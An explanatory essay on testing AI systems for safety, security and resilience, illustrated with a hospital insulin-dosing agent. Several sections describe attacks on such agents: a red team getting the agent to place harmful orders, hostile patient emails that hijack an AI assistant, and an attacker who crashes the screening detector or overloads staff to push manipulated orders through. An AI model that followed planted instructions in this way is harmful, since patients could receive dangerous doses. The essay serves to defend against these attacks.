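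Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that defences fail, and Avižienis and colleagues write that systems are never totally safe or secure because faults are unavoidable. The doubt about the third premise is whether recovery helps. Recovery can protect later patients, even though it cannot bring back one who has died. If a faulty update harms one patient an hour, a hospital that notices and rolls it back within two hours prevents 22 of the 24 injuries it would have caused in a day. A fairer objection is that some systems hardly need to recover. If a program that picks photographs for the hospital newsletter breaks, staff can pick them by hand for a month. Avižienis and colleagues accept that a given system may not need every property, so the argument should require resilience in proportion to how much people depend on the system.

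One objection to combining safety, security and resilience is that it can hide which one failed. A hospital that learns only that its system is "not trustworthy" doesn't know whether to retrain the model, tighten access controls or hire more pharmacists. One of the three can also be left out without anyone noticing. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on a Meta language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. Word counts are weak evidence, but medical devices are a better example. US device makers already worked under a risk management framework for safety, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022.

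*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that developers can give a false sense of assurance when they borrow established safety and security terms without the rigour behind them. *The Conscience Fallacy* similarly argues that AI companies' "safety frameworks" are closer to security, because they enforce boundaries the developer chose and do not show that the whole system's risk is acceptable.

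These are good reasons to report safety, security and resilience separately, but they don't rule out a single requirement. A roadworthiness inspector checks a car's brakes, lights and tyres, fails the car if any of them is dangerous, and records which. An AI system can likewise have one requirement to meet and separate tests for each property.

### Why safety evidence does not carry over to security

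Safety and security have to be tested separately because, as Qi and colleagues observe, a failure that happens by accident one time in a million might happen every time for an attacker who controls its trigger.

Suppose one dose order in a million triggers a tenfold overdose, and the hospital processes 1,000 orders a day. The fault will appear by accident about once in 1,000 days. A tester who ran a million realistic orders would have a 37% chance of never seeing it. If p is the accidental rate and a is the share of orders that an attacker submits with the trigger in them, the overall rate of overdoses is

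(1 − a) × p + a

If p is one in a million and a is one in 10,000, the rate is about 1 in 9,900. That is 101 times the accidental rate, even though the model has not changed.

The attacker first has to find the trigger, but he can search much faster than the hospital takes orders. If he can run 100 test orders a second on a copy of the model, random guessing will find a one-in-a-million fault in under three hours on average. A cleverer search would take less time.

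Engineers use fault trees to trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it, and attack trees to do the same for an attack. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) explains how the two diagrams differ when any one of several causes is enough. A fault tree combines the probabilities of all the causes, because any of them might occur, while an attack tree takes the highest, because the attacker will choose the best route.

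Imagine three routes to a dangerous order, with accidental probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3% a year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 5.9%

Repairing the two less likely faults roughly halves this, to 3%. Suppose that a deliberate attack through the same three routes would succeed 10%, 20% and 90% of the time. An attacker with one attempt would choose the third route and have a 90% chance of success, even after the hospital closed the other two. Almost every repair improves safety, but security may not improve until the worst weakness is fixed.

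The usual formula for risk, probability times severity, also needs care because it treats the two as independent, as Menon and Vidalis point out in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*. A pipe is no more likely to burst in an important server room, but a thief is more likely to attack a system that offers a bigger reward. If a hospital extends its dosing system from five wards to fifty, an accident that affects every ward becomes ten times as harmful, while an attack becomes both more harmful and more likely.

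Menon and Vidalis make a similar point about backup systems. Buying a second dosing model from another company protects against a fault in the first. It may protect less against an attacker, who can target both models and gains another possible way in with each extra supplier.

Attack results can also make a safeguard look less useful than it is. Qi and colleagues note that a guardrail may reduce accidental harm even if determined attackers can get past it. A filter that fails against most adaptive attacks could still stop a confused patient from receiving a dangerous answer, so a hospital might make ordinary patients less safe by removing it after it failed a security test.

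### Four relations between the properties

Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods of analysing safety and security together. They sorted the interactions between the two into four kinds, following earlier work by Kriaa and colleagues. The same kinds apply to resilience.

| Relation | What it means | Example in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | One property needs another | A cap on insulin orders protects patients only if an intruder cannot edit it |
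| Reinforcement | A measure for one property helps another | Restricting an agent to one ward limits the damage from both its own errors and a hijacking |
| Conflict | A measure for one property weakens another | Adversarial training makes an image model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary scans |
| Independence | A measure for one property does not affect another | Encrypting a stored spare copy of the weights does not change the doses the model recommends |

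Whether safety and security reinforce each other can depend on the details. A log of everything an agent does serves both, because it helps investigators after accidents and attacks. But if the log contains patients' records and the hospital protects it poorly, it also puts those records at risk of theft.

Kolb and colleagues concluded that engineers still understood these interactions poorly. None of the 14 methods they surveyed introduced new ways to represent the interactions or new measures of the trade-offs. One method puts failures and attacks in the same diagram without distinguishing them, which lets engineers keep using their existing software but prevents them from studying conflicts between the two. The survey covered work up to 2020, so newer methods may do better.

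### Doors that fail safe or fail secure

The classic conflict between safety and security is the locked door, which Kolb and colleagues used to compare the methods. People inside may die in a fire if the door is locked, but a burglar can walk in if it is unlocked. An electric lock must therefore be designed either to release during a power cut (fail-safe) or to stay locked (fail-secure). Karanikas (2018) gives the locked cockpit door as another example. It keeps hijackers out but can also keep out crew members who need to help a pilot.

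The hospital faces the same choice with the detector that screens patients' emails for hostile instructions. If the detector crashes, the software can let messages through unscreened or hold them back. Holding them delays the response to a patient reporting chest pain, while letting them through exposes the AI assistant to attack.

An attacker may be able to crash the detector just before sending his email, much as a burglar can set off a fire alarm to release a lock. The crash and the attack are then not independent, so multiplying their estimated frequencies is the wrong way to work out how often they will coincide.

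The designer can often avoid the choice by separating the functions. Many fire exits open from the inside with a push bar but stay locked from the outside. Similarly, the hospital could pass unscreened emails to its staff, who need to read them, and withhold them from the assistant until the detector is working again. This takes staff time, but the patient with chest pain does not have to wait.

### Urgent patches and renewed testing

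Security engineers want to install a fix as soon as it is available, but safety engineers want to test any change to a critical system first, because the fix may introduce a new fault. Menon and Vidalis list this among the common conflicts between the two fields.

The delay can be long for an AI model. Suppose a supplier discovers a weakness and offers a retrained version of the dosing model. The hospital wants the new version to complete 3,000 test orders without a dangerous dose, and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each one. The checks take 100 hours, or two weeks if five pharmacists each spend ten hours a week on them. If the chance of an attack is 1% a day, the chance of at least one in those two weeks is about 13%.

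Let A be the chance of an attack during testing and Hₐ the harm it would do. Let B be the chance that the new version has a dangerous fault that testing would catch, and H_b the harm that fault would do. Installing the new version at once is better on average if

A × Hₐ > B × H_b

If B is 2%, the hospital should install the update immediately unless a faulty version would do more than about 6.5 times as much harm as the attack. That is quite possible, since a faulty update could affect every patient, while an attack might affect only a few.

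The hospital can compromise by keeping the old version for two weeks but removing the agent's permission to place orders, so that doctors see only suggestions. If the weakness lies in one kind of input, the hospital can block that input with a rule in ordinary code, which is much quicker to test than a retrained model. A supplier that keeps such rules separate from the model makes this conflict easier to manage.

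### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Safety engineers usually want everyone to know how an accident happened so that others can avoid it. Security engineers have reason to disclose less, since a full account of an attack that still works shows others how to carry it out. A hospital that published the exact email that hijacked its AI assistant would endanger every other hospital using the same product.

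The conflict also affects how much to disclose before anything goes wrong. Tallam notes that releasing information to make a model easier to understand can also help attackers. But outside researchers need some of that information to find dangerous errors, and a supplier can use security as an excuse to hide poor results. Secrecy also gives little protection if attackers already know about a weakness.

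Governments have had the same difficulty with nuclear technology. Qi and colleagues report that US officials often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, which could expose weaknesses in US systems.

A workable compromise is to release information in stages. The supplier tells regulators and affected hospitals immediately, gives trusted testers the technical details, and publishes a full account once customers have installed a fix. It should publicly disclose that an incident occurred, and how severe it was, much earlier. The full account should have a firm deadline, because without one a supplier could delay both the fix and an embarrassing disclosure.

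Resilience can conflict with security as well. Menon and Vidalis note that a common response to an attack is to switch the system off and restore a back-up, whereas safety-critical systems usually need to degrade gradually. If another hospital program gets its allergy warnings from the dosing service, cutting off the service would contain the intruder but also stop the warnings.

### Average scores, minimums and joint assurance cases

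Suppose the hospital wants its dosing agent to order insulin on ten wards. The hospital tests 3,000 realistic orders and finds no dangerous dose. A red team tries 100 attack scenarios, with up to 100 attempts at each, and gets the agent to place a harmful order in 20 of the scenarios. In an outage drill, 95% of urgent orders reach patients on time. The hospital has set a minimum for each of the three properties: safety, security and resilience.

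| Property | Result | Score out of 100 | Minimum | Meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No dangerous dose in 3,000 orders | 100 | No dangerous dose in 3,000 orders | Yes |
| Security | Withstood 80 of 100 attack scenarios | 80 | 95 of 100 scenarios | No |
| Resilience | 95% of urgent orders on time in a drill | 95 | 90% on time | Yes |

The average score is about 92, so the agent would pass if the pass mark were 90. If the hospital counted security twice, the average would fall to about 89 and the agent would fail. The tests do not determine which weighting is right. The scores also measure different things, and a point gained for punctual orders does not make up for a point lost to hijacked ones. Like NIST, Lin and colleagues reject offsetting safety and security against each other in this way. An average may help a buyer rank acceptable systems, but the buyer should not use it to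 decide whether a system is acceptable.

With a minimum for each property, a good result on one can't hide a bad result on another, and the hospital can see what to fix. This fits Avižienis and colleagues' advice to specify how frequent and severe failures may be for each property, given stated kinds of fault and a stated environment. But a minimum can be too strict. Avižienis and colleagues describe a planned US air traffic control system that was originally allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 relaxed the limit to five minutes.

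Separate minimums also overlook interactions. To find those, the hospital can write a joint assurance case, a structured argument that sets out what must be true for the system to be acceptable and gives evidence for each claim. Suppose it responds to the failed security test by capping insulin orders in the pharmacy software and having a pharmacist review every order. Its case might look like this:

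| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders are rarer than 1 in 1,000 in ordinary use | No dangerous dose in 3,000 test orders | The test orders may not resemble real ones |
| No order above the cap goes through | A check of the pharmacy software | An intruder may be able to edit the cap |
| Pharmacists catch harmful orders below the cap | They caught 98 of 100 planted errors | An attacker may use the kinds of error they missed |
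| Urgent patients get their insulin during an outage | 95% of urgent orders were on time in the drill | The drill may have used staff who have other duties in a real attack |

Multiplying the red team's 20% success rate by the pharmacists' 2% miss rate is valid only if the attacker picks his errors at random. In that case, 0.4% of attacks would reach a patient. If he knows which errors pharmacists overlook, the figure could be close to 20%.

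The claims have a worse problem when read together, because the third and fourth rely on the same pharmacists. An attacker could overload the service on five wards, forcing the pharmacists to work out doses there by hand, and then send manipulated orders through the other five while few people are free to review them. The review and the drill each went well because the hospital tested them on different days.

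The hospital could make the software hold every order until a pharmacist approves it, but urgent orders would then wait during an attack. The hospital therefore also needs enough staff on call to handle urgent orders, and a new drill that simulates the outage and the manipulated orders at the same time.

The people who write an assurance case choose its claims and usually want the system to pass, and a long document can look convincing even when its evidence is weak. Someone who had no part in building the system should therefore look for flaws in the argument. The security claims also need an expiry date, because attackers' methods improve over time.

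The hospital should use the minimums and the joint case together, and apply the minimums to the whole system. The red team measured how often the agent placed a harmful order, but only orders that get past the cap and the pharmacists endanger patients. The team could repeat its 100 scenarios during the combined drill. The system would meet the security minimum if five or fewer harmful orders got through and fail otherwise, regardless of its average.
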